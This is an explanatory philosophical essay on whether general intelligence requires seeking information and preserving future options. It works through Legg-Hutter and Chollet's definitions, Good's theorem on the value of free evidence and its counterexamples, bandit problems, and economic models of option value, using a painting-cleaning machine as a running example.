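# Does general intelligence require seeking information and keeping future options open?

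## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across a wide range of tasks and environments. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that learning patterns from a large body of data is not enough for general intelligence. They argue that a system must also be able to get information by acting on the world, and to preserve and expand its future options. Critics reply either that standard decision theory already implies a system should do these things whenever they are useful, or that a system could be generally intelligent without acting at all.

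Suppose two machines clean old paintings. Both have a record of past restorations in which 95 out of 100 similar paintings came through a certain solvent unharmed, and both predict that the next painting will too. The first machine relies on the record alone and wipes the whole canvas. The second dabs solvent on a few square millimetres at the edge and checks the swab for colour before touching the rest. It learns something about this painting that was not in the record, and it delays a step it could not reverse, because dissolved paint cannot be put back. The dispute is over whether a system that lacked those two abilities could still be generally intelligent.

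### Two definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The psychologists emphasized learning and adapting. Legg and Hutter took this to imply that the agent does not know its environment beforehand and will meet situations it could not fully anticipate.

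In their formal version an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Write $\pi$ for the agent, $\mu$ for an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ for the total reward the agent can expect there, which by stipulation never exceeds 1. Write $K(\mu)$ for the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The agent's universal intelligence is then a sum over the set $E$ of all computable environments that meet the stipulation:

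$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. A chess computer scores badly because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in trivially simple ones. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward scores higher. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a test for it. The value of $K$ also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter think this matters little, since changing the language shifts $K$ by at most a constant. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, counters that a suitable choice of language makes any software agent optimal by this measure.

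Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from a different worry: developers can buy skill at any task they know in advance, with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. For each task the score is, schematically,

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

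and he averages this over tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones. Generalisation difficulty is how far a program that copes with new situations has to depart from the simplest program that did well in training. Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. General intelligence for him always has a scope, and he thinks that the tasks relevant to humans are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

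These definitions differ in how much action they build in. Every environment in Legg and Hutter's sum proceeds only after the agent acts, so their definition assumes an agent that chooses actions. Chollet's learner trains on a "curriculum", a sequence of situations, responses and feedback that can come from a teacher or from the learner's own choices. His formula gives little direct credit for asking good questions. It counts only relevant and new information as experience, so it doesn't penalize a learner for sitting through a thousand useless examples. Choosing examples well helps mainly by making the learner more likely to reach the required skill at all.

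### Fitting, updating and acting

Function approximation means adjusting a parameterised function until its outputs closely match given examples, and Bennett describes most of modern machine learning this way. Chollet insists that "Intelligence is not curve-fitting", and illustrates this with positions on a line, where −0.75 is labelled False and 0.15 is labelled True. The rule "True if greater than zero" fits both points but fails on a new point, −0.1, which is labelled True. A program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The better program in this example only stores more data and runs no experiment, so one can fully accept Chollet's slogan while denying that intelligence has to act.

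A passive learner's data do not depend on anything it does. An active learner chooses queries, experiments or actions and so affects which data it receives. The same system can switch from one to the other. For example, a language model is passive while it trains on a fixed collection of text, but becomes active if it later chooses its own web searches and learns from the results.

Conditionalisation is the Bayesian rule for updating: the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability given the evidence received. Say the cleaning machine starts, from its record, with a probability of 0.05 that the paint is soluble. Colour shows on the swab with probability 0.95 if the paint is soluble, and with probability 0.05 if it is not, because dirt can pass for pigment. If colour shows, the new probability is

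$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05} = 0.5$$

and a risk of one in twenty has become even odds. The calculation only moves probability between descriptions that the machine could already entertain. That set of descriptions is its hypothesis space. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, makes much of this: conditionalisation re-weights the hypotheses in the space and never adds one.

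An agent acts according to its policy, a rule that gives an action for every history of past actions and observations. For example, "Swab the edge; wipe the canvas only if the swab is clean" is part of a policy. A policy chooses among primitive actions, which are single outputs such as a key press or a motor command. An effective option is an outcome that the agent can reliably bring about through some sequence of primitive actions, such as a clean painting with its paint intact. The number of primitive actions is a poor guide to the number of effective options. Adding ten buttons that do nothing gives the agent ten more primitive actions but no more effective options. After a wipe that ruins the painting, the machine's arm can still move as freely as before, but the machine can no longer produce a clean, intact painting. A trap is a state from which the agent can never again reach some valuable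 outcome.

### The argument in five steps

The claim has no standard statement, and different authors argue for different parts of it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) holds that agents for diverse tasks must know how their own actions change what happens, so recognising patterns or reproducing demonstrations is not enough. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) argues that general intelligence requires seeking information. The physicist Alex Wissner-Gross has argued that it requires keeping future options open, and in a talk he described intelligence as a force that acts to maximise future freedom of action. The version below is a reconstruction that combines these parts, and none of these authors has proposed it in this form.

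1. A general intelligence must cope with environments that nobody prepared it for.
2. In many such environments, the information it needs comes only through action.
3. Some actions close off others before the agent knows what those others are worth.
4. Fitting given data and updating on given evidence secure neither the information nor the options.
5. So general intelligence requires both a capacity to seek information and a capacity to keep options open.

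The first premise is nearly true by definition. Legg and Hutter take it from psychologists, and Chollet, though he insists on scope, also wants tasks that the system's developers did not know in advance. The "many" in the premise about action is well supported. Thomas cites the standard case from the theory of causation. Two quantities can vary together because the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. All three arrangements can produce identical observations, but they differ in what happens when someone intervenes to set one of the quantities.

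Legg and Hutter give an example of an action that closes off others. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". An intelligent player soon says "Yes" every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. Legg and Hutter conclude that "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. The example shows that an ordinary action can be a trap. No ability protects an agent from a trap it has had no sign of, so we can at most require it to guard against irreversible losses it has some reason to suspect.

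Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. It is true of conditionalisation alone, which fixes the machine's beliefs once the swab has come back but includes no instruction to take one. But a Bayesian agent also picks the action with the highest expected utility, which may well be taking the swab. The premise supports the conclusion only if it holds for the updating rule and the choice rule together, and its truth for conditionalisation alone does not establish that. Somebody else might also do the seeking. Thomas thinks this already happens in conversations with language models, where the human user supplies the conjectures, the targeted probes and the criticism. He credits the resulting insight to the user, but a critic could equally take it as evidence that a useful intelligence need not do its own probing.

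An agent that does badly in many environments can still do well in most, so doing badly in many does not show that it lacks general intelligence. On Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that cannot seek information has its score reduced by the reward it loses in each environment as a result, weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and summed over environments. The reduction may be large, but the measure is graded and has no threshold below which an agent stops being intelligent. The claim that general intelligence requires seeking information therefore depends on choosing a threshold.

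### What "requires" could mean

In the constitutive sense, the claim is that seeking information and keeping options open are part of what general intelligence is. Bennett builds seeking information into the definition by describing artificial general intelligence as an artificial scientist that can plan and perform useful experiments and balance exploring against using what it knows. Thomas defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and holds that creating such knowledge without limit requires agency, including the ability to rewrite one's own objectives. Much of the claim about seeking information follows directly from such definitions, so anyone who doubts the claim will reject the definition. Thomas offers his definitions as conventions, not empirical findings. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six rival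 definitions and finds that none is widely accepted. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen judges them as more or less satisfactory rather than as true or false.

A proof that general intelligence requires seeking information and keeping options open would be more useful than a definition that includes them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives this kind of proof for a different property. It shows that an agent that meets a standard of performance across goals must have an approximate model of its environment. The proof derives a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's policy, with an error that shrinks as the agent gets better or its goals get more complex.

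Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, counts a property as necessary only if lacking it would stop a system from meeting the definition of general intelligence across some non-trivial class of domains. The purpose of this test is sound, since humans are the only known example and it is easy to mistake a human trait for a requirement. But the test is lenient enough that eyesight might pass it. Bakshi also defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire competence in any domain "given sufficient time and information". This definition assumes the system is given the information it needs, whereas the claim under discussion is that the system must be able to find it.

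In the developmental sense, a system must have sought information, or kept its options open, in order to become generally intelligent. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* makes a claim of this kind, that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration facilitates it. The paper's supporting argument is that an agent that explores less thoroughly cannot be expected to gain more capabilities than one that explores more. This is weaker than the conclusion, because it does not rule out an agent that learns from what others have explored. Chollet gives the example of a ten-year-old who has learned only how to get the most sweets and would cope badly with later life. He remarks that curiosity often drives the games and seemingly useless learning that prepare children better. Even if every intelligence had to develop this way, an exact copy of a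 developed one would have the same abilities without having gone through that development, so a developmental requirement is about what causes intelligence and is not part of the concept.

In the instrumental sense, a capable agent will seek information and keep options open because doing so serves its goals, whatever they are. The best-known result is I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian decision-maker. On this reading, the two behaviours are consequences of intelligence. Wissner-Gross reverses the relationship, suggesting in Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of possible futures. Edge's *Intelligence As a Property* describes tool use and social cooperation as side effects of a process that maximises future freedom of action.

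If the five steps succeed, they show that an agent without the two capacities would perform badly in many environments. For anyone who defines intelligence by performance, this supports a constitutive requirement. The steps don't show how an agent must have acquired the capacities, so the developmental claim needs separate evidence.

### Capacities, drives, and the two halves

The conclusion is about capacities, which differ from drives. A drive makes an agent value information, or open options, for their own sake. Legg and Hutter describe two agents that illustrate the difference. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and keeps using it. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the quick earner has 90 and the explorer has 36. Once exploration is over, their totals after $n$ cycles are $0.9n$ and $n -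 64$, so the explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at cycle 1,000. An agent with the capacity to explore, and a fair estimate of these rewards, would explore if it expected to run for longer than 640 cycles and otherwise take the 0.9. An agent with a strong enough drive would explore in either case, and would earn less over a short run.

A machine could also value open options above all else. It might then never clean a painting, because cleaning it removes the choice of leaving it as it is. Wissner-Gross's proposal is about a drive of this sort. So is work on maximising empowerment, a measure of an agent's influence over its own later observations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Causal Entropic Forces* calls the two essentially the same concept. Evidence that such drives produce clever-looking behaviour does not show that intelligence requires them.

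Neither half of the claim implies the other. Inside Science describes a program that moves a cart to keep a rod upright, because letting the rod fall would sharply reduce the number of futures still open. The program doesn't need to find anything out to do this. Likewise, a machine that locked every painting in a vault would keep the option of cleaning them but learn nothing about the paint. Conversely, a machine could learn exactly what each layer of a painting contained by dissolving the whole painting and analysing the liquid, but this would destroy every option worth having. Chollet notes a milder and more common form of this problem, in which novelty-seeking that speeds up learning can also be more dangerous.

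In the cautious machine, seeking information and keeping options open work together, since delaying the wipe is worthwhile mainly because the swab is about to provide useful information. But they are separate abilities, and an argument that general intelligence requires one does not show that it requires the other.

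## What Bayesian theory says about seeking evidence

Conditionalisation does not require an agent to look for evidence, but Bayesian decision theory adds a rule for choosing acts. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Running a test is an act, so the agent can compare the test's expected utility with that of the other acts available to it.

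Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, think that I. J. Good confused two maxims. One is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which says that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. The other is that they should always seek new evidence when it is free. Good claimed that his theorem established Carnap's principle, but Bradley and Steele point out that it concerns seeking new evidence. The machine that wiped the whole canvas based on its record could have used every entry in that record correctly and still failed to seek evidence it could easily have got.

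### What a test is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between two acts. Act A is worth 10 if some statement S is true and nothing if it is false. Act B is worth 6 either way. The agent gives S a probability of 0.5, so A has an expected value of 5, and without more information the agent chooses B.

Suppose the agent can first take a perfect test of S. Half the time the test will show that S is true, and the agent will take A and get 10. The other half of the time, the agent will take B and get 6. Choosing after the test is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. This is 2 more than choosing without the test, so the value of information is 2, and the agent should be willing to give up as much as 2 in payoff to take the test.

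A test that is right 80% of the time, whether S is true or false, is worth less. A positive result raises the probability of S to 0.8 and makes A worth 8. A negative result lowers it to 0.2 and makes A worth 2, so the agent takes B. The two results are equally likely, so choosing after the test is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.

More generally, if the test is right with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 0.5, then a positive result makes A worth $10q$. The agent switches to A only if this is more than 6. So a test with an accuracy of 60% or less is worth nothing here, because it can't change what the agent does, even if it shifts the agent's beliefs. Above 60%, the test is worth $5q - 3$.

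The agent can also do worse by testing. One time in ten, the 80% test comes out positive when S is false, and the agent gets nothing instead of 6. The test is still worth having because its benefits outweigh this loss on average.

### Good's theorem

Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian decision-maker's expected utility, and raises it whenever the evidence might lead to a better choice. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces the idea to two unpublished pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

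The proof takes a few lines. For each act $a$ and each possible test result $e$, let $f(a,e)$ be the probability of $e$ multiplied by the expected utility of $a$ given $e$. For the 80% test the values are:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Act B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Best in the column | 4 | 3 | 7 |

An agent that decides without testing has to choose one row and gets its total. An agent that tests first can choose the best entry in each column. Let $a^*$ be the row with the highest total. In every column, the best entry is at least as large as the entry for $a^*$. Adding up the columns gives

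$$\sum_e \max_a f(a,e) \;\ge\; \sum_e f(a^*,e) \;=\; \max_a \sum_e f(a,e)$$

The left side is the value of choosing after the test, and the right side is the value of choosing now. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. If a government wants the highest total income, giving each US state the tax regime that is best for it yields at least as much as any single regime for the whole country.

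The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has a single probability function and maximises expected utility.
- Testing is free. It changes no payoffs and leaves the same acts available.
- The decision to test neither affects the relevant facts nor gives evidence about them.
- The agent is certain that it will conditionalise on the result and then choose the best act.
- The possible results exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent learns exactly which one occurred.

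Some exceptions are easy to accept. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Bradley and Steele give the example of learning who the murderer is before deciding whether to read a detective novel. In both cases, looking spoils something the agent values, and the agent can include that loss in its calculation.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a stranger case. A reliable predictor has guessed whether you will look out of the window to see if it is raining. She put 1 dollar in a black box if she guessed that you would look, or 2 dollars in a white box if she guessed that you would not, and left the other box empty. You think both guesses are equally likely. If you choose a box without looking outside, you take the white one, which is worth 1 dollar on average. If you look, you become confident that she predicted it,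 so you take the black box, which by your present estimate is worth only 50 cents. Learning that you looked is what misleads you, since the weather has nothing to do with the money.

The theorem also depends on how an agent evaluates acts. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent judges an act partly by what the act is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone and leave a visible 1,000 dollars behind. Suppose you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. If you follow evidential decision theory, you will refuse to look, because you would then take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

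### Planning several steps ahead

Good's theorem covers one test followed by one choice. In most environments, an agent acts many times, and its ordinary actions also give it information. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* mentions the standard model of this, the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent must balance using the option that looks best so far against trying others that may be better.

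We can turn the earlier example into a small bandit. The agent now chooses between A and B in each of $n$ rounds. S is either true in every round or false in every round, and there is no separate test. The agent can find out about S only by taking A and seeing whether it pays. Let $p$ be the probability of S, and let $V_n(p)$ be the most the agent can expect to earn over $n$ rounds, with $V_0(p) = 0$. Then

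$$V_n(p) = \max\{\,6 + V_{n-1}(p),\;\; 10np + 6(n-1)(1-p)\,\}$$

The first expression is the value of taking B now, which earns the agent 6 and gives it no new information. The second is the value of taking A now. If S is true, the agent earns 10 in this round and every later one. If S is false, it earns nothing in this round and takes B from then on.

With $p = 0.5$ and one round left, B is better because its expected payoff is 6 and A's is 5. With two rounds left, trying A first has an expected total of 13, compared with 12 for taking B twice, so the agent explores. With $p = 0.1$, exploring is better only if at least 14 rounds remain.

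A Bayes-optimal policy is one that gets the most reward on average, given the agent's starting probabilities. It explores exactly when the agent's own estimates imply that exploring will increase that average, and it needs no extra reward for curiosity. But the agent has to compare whole policies. An agent that maximised only its next reward would choose B in every round and never find out about S, even if it updated its probabilities perfectly.

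The same method accounts for irreversible losses. Suppose that a failed attempt at A ended the game. When $p = 0.5$, trying A would then be worth $5n$ and taking B throughout would be worth $6n$, so the agent would never try A, however many rounds it had. Keeping B available matters here because of the rewards B will give later, which is the basic idea behind option value.

Planning over whole policies also prevents the mistake of inferring from Good's theorem that an agent should always collect the next piece of free evidence before it acts. Skyrms imagines someone who always has more free information available and can always put off the decision. If that person followed this rule, they would never act. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing after seeing the evidence, so it cannot justify a strategy that never reaches a choice.

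Working out a Bayes-optimal policy can take a great deal of computation. With two acts and two possible observations at each step, there are more than a trillion possible histories after 20 steps. Some problems, like the small bandit, have a structure that avoids this, but many do not. A real system may therefore do better with a rough built-in tendency to explore than by attempting the full calculation. That would be because its computation is limited, not because Bayesian decision theory gives the wrong answer.

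### Avoiding evidence to avoid risk

The best-known challenge to the theorem is to reject expected utility theory. Many people prefer a certain $1,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1,000, a 10% chance of $2,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, but many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. Expected utility theory doesn't allow both preferences, whatever value someone places on each amount of money. This is called the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais.

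The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows it. As Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, her calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much. Expected utility is the special case $r(x) = x$. Their main example of a cautious agent has $r(x) = x^2$, which gives uncertain improvements less weight than expected utility does.

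If we apply this function to the 80% test, the cautious agent turns the test down. Choosing B without testing is worth 6. If it tests, a positive result will make A worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, so it will switch to A. Seen from before the test, this gives a 10% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 6 and a 40% chance of 10, which is worth

$$0 + 0.9^2 \times 6 + 0.4^2 \times 4 = 5.5$$

The agent would pay to avoid a free test that an ordinary Bayesian would pay to take. It would still accept the perfect test, which has no chance of misleading it and is worth 6 + 0.5² × 4 = 7. This fits Buchak's explanation that relevant evidence nearly always carries some risk of leading to a worse choice. The benefits always outweigh that risk for an expected utility maximiser, but they may not for a cautious agent.

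Some decision theorists treat this result as a reason to reject Buchak's theory, because refusing free evidence seems plainly irrational to them. Ahmed and Salow reply that this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. Anyone who thinks it can be rational to avoid risk will also think it can be rational to avoid the risk of misleading evidence.

In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye defends a version of the theorem that the cautious agent can accept. Without the test the agent has two plans, A and B. With the test it has four, because it can choose either act after either result. One of the four is to take B whatever the result, so testing cannot hurt an agent that will stick to the plan that looked best beforehand. Ye proves that more informative experiments always make at least as many plans available, where a plan specifies how likely the agent is to take each act in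 each state of the world. But this defence requires the agent to keep to its plan even after a positive result has made A look better. Many decision theorists think a rational agent should decide afresh at each point, and on their view the problem remains.

### Evidence that makes beliefs less definite

An agent may not have a precise probability for every statement. Bradley and Steele represent such an agent with a set of probability functions, which they compare to a committee whose members each have precise beliefs.

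In their example, 10 black and 10 white marbles are split between two urns, 10 marbles in each, but you don't know how the colours are divided. A fair coin toss decides which urn a marble will be drawn from. You can bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. Before the toss, the probability of black is 0.5, because the urns are equally likely to be chosen and together hold as many black marbles as white, so the bet is worth 1. If you find out which urn was chosen, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet anything from −1 to 3.

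Suppose you always choose the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest. After learning which urn it is, you would refuse the bet and get nothing. You can foresee this, so you would pay almost 1 to avoid finding out.

Bradley and Steele recommend a more permissive rule, under which you rule out an option only if every committee member thinks some other option is better. They prove that this rule never forbids getting free evidence, because Good's theorem applies to each member separately. The rule still permits someone to pay to avoid free evidence. They accept this, and replace the claim that avoiding free evidence is irrational with the weaker claim that it is never required. A defender of precise probabilities could fairly say that even permitting it is a drawback.

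### Not trusting yourself with the evidence

Neth keeps precise probabilities and expected utility, and drops only the assumption that the agent is certain it will conditionalise on what it learns. Suppose Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can refuse to bet on the second toss, or bet on heads or tails, winning 1 dollar if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong. At present she would refuse, since either bet loses 50 cents on average. But she thinks there is some probability $\varepsilon$ that seeing the first toss would make her commit the gambler's fallacy, become confident that the second toss will come out the other way, and bet on it. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth $-\varepsilon/2$ dollars to her, so she expects to do better by not seeing it.

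The first toss was useless to Ann anyway, but Neth gives a second case in which the coin may be biased, so the first toss is informative. If Ann updates correctly, she will make a bet that gains a third of a dollar on average, but if she overreacts, she will make one that loses 2 dollars on average. Looking is a bad idea if she thinks the chance of overreacting is greater than one in seven.

Neth also proves that for any agent that gives positive probability to not conditionalising, there is some decision in which free evidence has negative value. The proof assumes that the agent's mistakes are not systematically linked to which act is best. Neth points out that any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction, so certainty about one's own future updating is hard to justify.

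Skyrms had already identified this assumption and illustrated it with Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. Skyrms's version of the theorem requires only that the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning. Roughly, if the agent knew now that it would later give a statement a probability of 0.8, it should give the statement that probability now. Ulysses does not regard the change he expects this way, so he has good reason to block his ears. In the second case, Ann should still look if she is fairly confident of updating well, so Neth's result does not mean that fallible agents should usually avoid evidence.

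### Not knowing exactly what you have learned

Evidence externalists hold that a person can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. Ahmed and Salow show how this could make it harmful to look, and Ye gives a simpler version of their example. A clock has no markings, and its single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4 in a circle. A glance tells you only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it. If it points at 1, you learn that it is at 4, 1 or 2.

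You can bet that the number is even or that it is odd, winning 40 cents if you are right and losing 60 if you are wrong. Before looking, you should refuse both bets. But if you look and the hand is at 1, your evidence leaves open one odd number and two even ones. You will then be two-thirds confident that the number is even, so you will bet on even and lose. You will bet wrongly at every position, so looking is certain to cost you 60 cents.

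Ahmed and Salow argue that you cannot work out the hand's position from your evidence. Only one position gives the evidence "4, 1 or 2", so you could infer that the hand was at 1 if you knew that this was your evidence, but they say that in this case you do not know that. They also respond to the objection that a glance would make you more confident in the middle position than in its neighbours. They reply that the problem remains as long as each neighbour gets a probability above 0.25, which could be true for someone whose guesses were right only one time in three.

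Epistemologists disagree about whether evidence can work like this, and Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle the question. A system would avoid the problem if it kept a definite record of its instrument readings and conditionalised on having received a particular reading, because it receives exactly one reading each time.

Ahmed and Salow replace Good's theorem with a principle they call Conditionality: a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The agent can do this by looking before it chooses. It can also program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of one metal and a different bet if it is made of another, without learning which metal it is. So an agent can sometimes get the benefit of information without having the information.

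### Whether failing to inquire is an epistemic fault

So far, this section has treated evidence as valuable because it helps an agent get what it wants. Philosophers of inquiry disagree about whether there are also purely epistemic reasons to gather it. Jane Friedman argues that the norms of inquiry can conflict with familiar norms about belief. For example, someone counting the windows of a skyscraper has excellent evidence about the people walking past, and ordinary epistemic norms permit her to form beliefs about them. But if she stops to do so, she will lose count. Friedman takes such conflicts as a reason to rethink epistemic norms to fit inquiry better. David Thorstad, among others, argues instead that there are no epistemic norms of inquiry.

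Campbell-Moore and Salow see reasons both for and against applying epistemic norms to gathering evidence. These norms apply most naturally to beliefs, but people also call it irresponsible to consult only one kind of source. They suggest that gathering evidence is epistemically rational if it leads to more accurate beliefs. For example, if a quick test would destroy the only sample and prevent a better test later, it seems epistemically responsible to wait. Judging beliefs themselves by their consequences is less plausible, because nobody should ignore evidence they already have in exchange for a promise of better evidence.

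Practical and epistemic reasons for inquiry can differ in the example of acts A and B, because a test can reduce the agent's expected inaccuracy without improving its choice. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the squared distance between a probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. With a probability of 0.5 for S, the agent's inaccuracy is 0.25. After a test that is right 55% of the time, it falls on average to 0.2475. The test doesn't help the agent choose between A and B, because no result would change the choice. The agent therefore loses nothing by ignoring the test if the reasons for inquiry are purely practical, but has a small reason to take it if some are epistemic.

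Buchak uses this distinction to soften her result, suggesting that a cautious agent may have practical reason to avoid evidence while still being epistemically required to gather it. Campbell-Moore and Salow object that if caution is a rational way to pursue money, it should also be a rational way to pursue accuracy. They prove that cautious agents will then sometimes have epistemic reasons, by their own standards, to avoid evidence. They leave open whether to reject this kind of caution or accept the conclusion.

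Even if there are epistemic reasons to inquire, they cannot require an agent to investigate everything. Campbell-Moore and Salow observe that testing an ambitious scientific theory matters more than counting blades of grass. An agent needs some ranking of questions to decide what to investigate, and accuracy about a single statement does not provide one.

### What remains of the fourth step

The fourth step is true of conditionalisation by itself, but it is false of full Bayesian decision theory under the assumptions of Good's theorem. An agent that compares whole policies by their expected utility will seek information when doing so raises expected utility, and will avoid an irreversible loss when the loss outweighs the benefit of the act that causes it.

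Most of the exceptions give little support to the fourth step. The cases from Buchak and from Bradley and Steele use a different decision theory, so they do not show a Bayesian agent going wrong. Ann and the person facing the unmarked clock refuse to look because refusing maximises their expected utility. Their cases show that free evidence is not always worth having, but they do not show that a Bayesian agent would pass up evidence that is worth having.

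The critics' reply has limits too. Bayesian decision theory takes as given the acts an agent can take and the hypotheses it can entertain. The agent can choose to run a test only if the test is among those acts, and it can value the result only if the result bears on those hypotheses. In the bandit example, an agent that follows a Bayes-optimal policy does have the capacity to seek information, since it tries A in order to learn about S. The reply therefore undermines the claim that intelligence needs something beyond Bayesian decision theory in order to explore, but it includes no example of a general intelligence that lacks the capacity to explore.

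## Why it can pay to keep options open

In the small bandit, the agent keeps act B available because it knows what reward B will give in later rounds. Keeping options open can also be valuable to an agent that does not yet know which one it will want. Economists have worked out when this is true and how much an open option is then worth.

### Choosing a menu before choosing from it

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies choices among menus, which are sets of things from which a person will later pick one. Suppose you have to order tomorrow's lunch today, and tomorrow is equally likely to be cold or hot. Soup will be worth 8 to you on a cold day and 2 on a hot one, and salad 3 on a cold day and 7 on a hot one. Ordering either one alone is worth 5 on average. Ordering both and choosing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5.

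If you already knew what you would want, a menu would be worth exactly as much as its best item, so having both dishes could never beat having the better one. Kreps allows for people who do strictly prefer having both. He assumes only that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and that if adding some items to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu brings none either. He proves that anyone who ranks menus consistently in this way ranks them as if by the formula

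$$V(M) = \sum_s p(s)\, \max_{x \in M} u(x,s)$$

Here $M$ is the menu, $s$ is a taste the person might turn out to have, $p(s)$ is the probability of that taste, and $u(x,s)$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with that taste. A menu is worth the expected value of whichever item turns out to be best.

An extra item makes a menu more valuable only if you would sometimes choose it, so the number of items is a poor measure of a menu's value. A sandwich worth 4 in either weather raises the value of a soup-only menu from 5 to 6, because you would choose it on hot days. It adds nothing to a menu that already has soup and salad, because you would never choose it.

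The formula has the same structure as the proof of Good's theorem, with items in place of acts and tastes in place of test results.

But Kreps's theorem shows only that people who like larger menus choose as if they were uncertain, not that uncertainty is the reason. Someone who ranked menus only by their number of items would also satisfy his conditions, and that person might just enjoy having choices. Gorno and Natenzon's *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* shows that expected value isn't the only possible explanation either. If someone never ranks a menu below a smaller one it contains, their ranking also fits that of an extreme pessimist, who judges each menu by the worst taste they might turn out to have.

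Kreps's formula doesn't determine a unique set of possible future tastes either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solve this problem by studying a richer set of choices, from which they can recover an essentially unique set of tastes. They also build on Kreps's later interpretation of his model as a model of unforeseen contingencies.

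Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, had people choose between menus of work contracts and then choose how much work to do under them. They found that 48% of subjects strictly preferred flexibility, and that a model of uncertain preferences described the link between the two choices well. This suggests that many of these people wanted flexibility because they were unsure what they would want later.

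### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, applied this kind of reasoning to irreversible decisions. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the model for a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now, later or never. Development cannot be undone. The planner knows the benefits of developing now, but not the later benefits of development or preservation. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop either everything or nothing.

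Suppose a council is deciding whether to flood a valley to make a reservoir. The reservoir will be worth 12 if the region stays wet and −8 if it dries out, and the two are equally likely. Flooding now is worth 2 on average. Waiting a year costs 1, whatever the council does afterwards.

If a reliable climate study will arrive during the year, the council can wait and flood the valley only if the news is good. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 5. If no news will arrive, the council will know no more next year than it does now, so it will flood the valley then and get 2 − 1 = 1.

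| | No news will arrive | News will arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Flood now | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 1 | 5 |

The council should wait if it expects news, because news is of no use once it has flooded the valley. Otherwise it should flood now, since waiting would only cost it money. The value of keeping the option open comes from the information the council expects to get while the option is still open.

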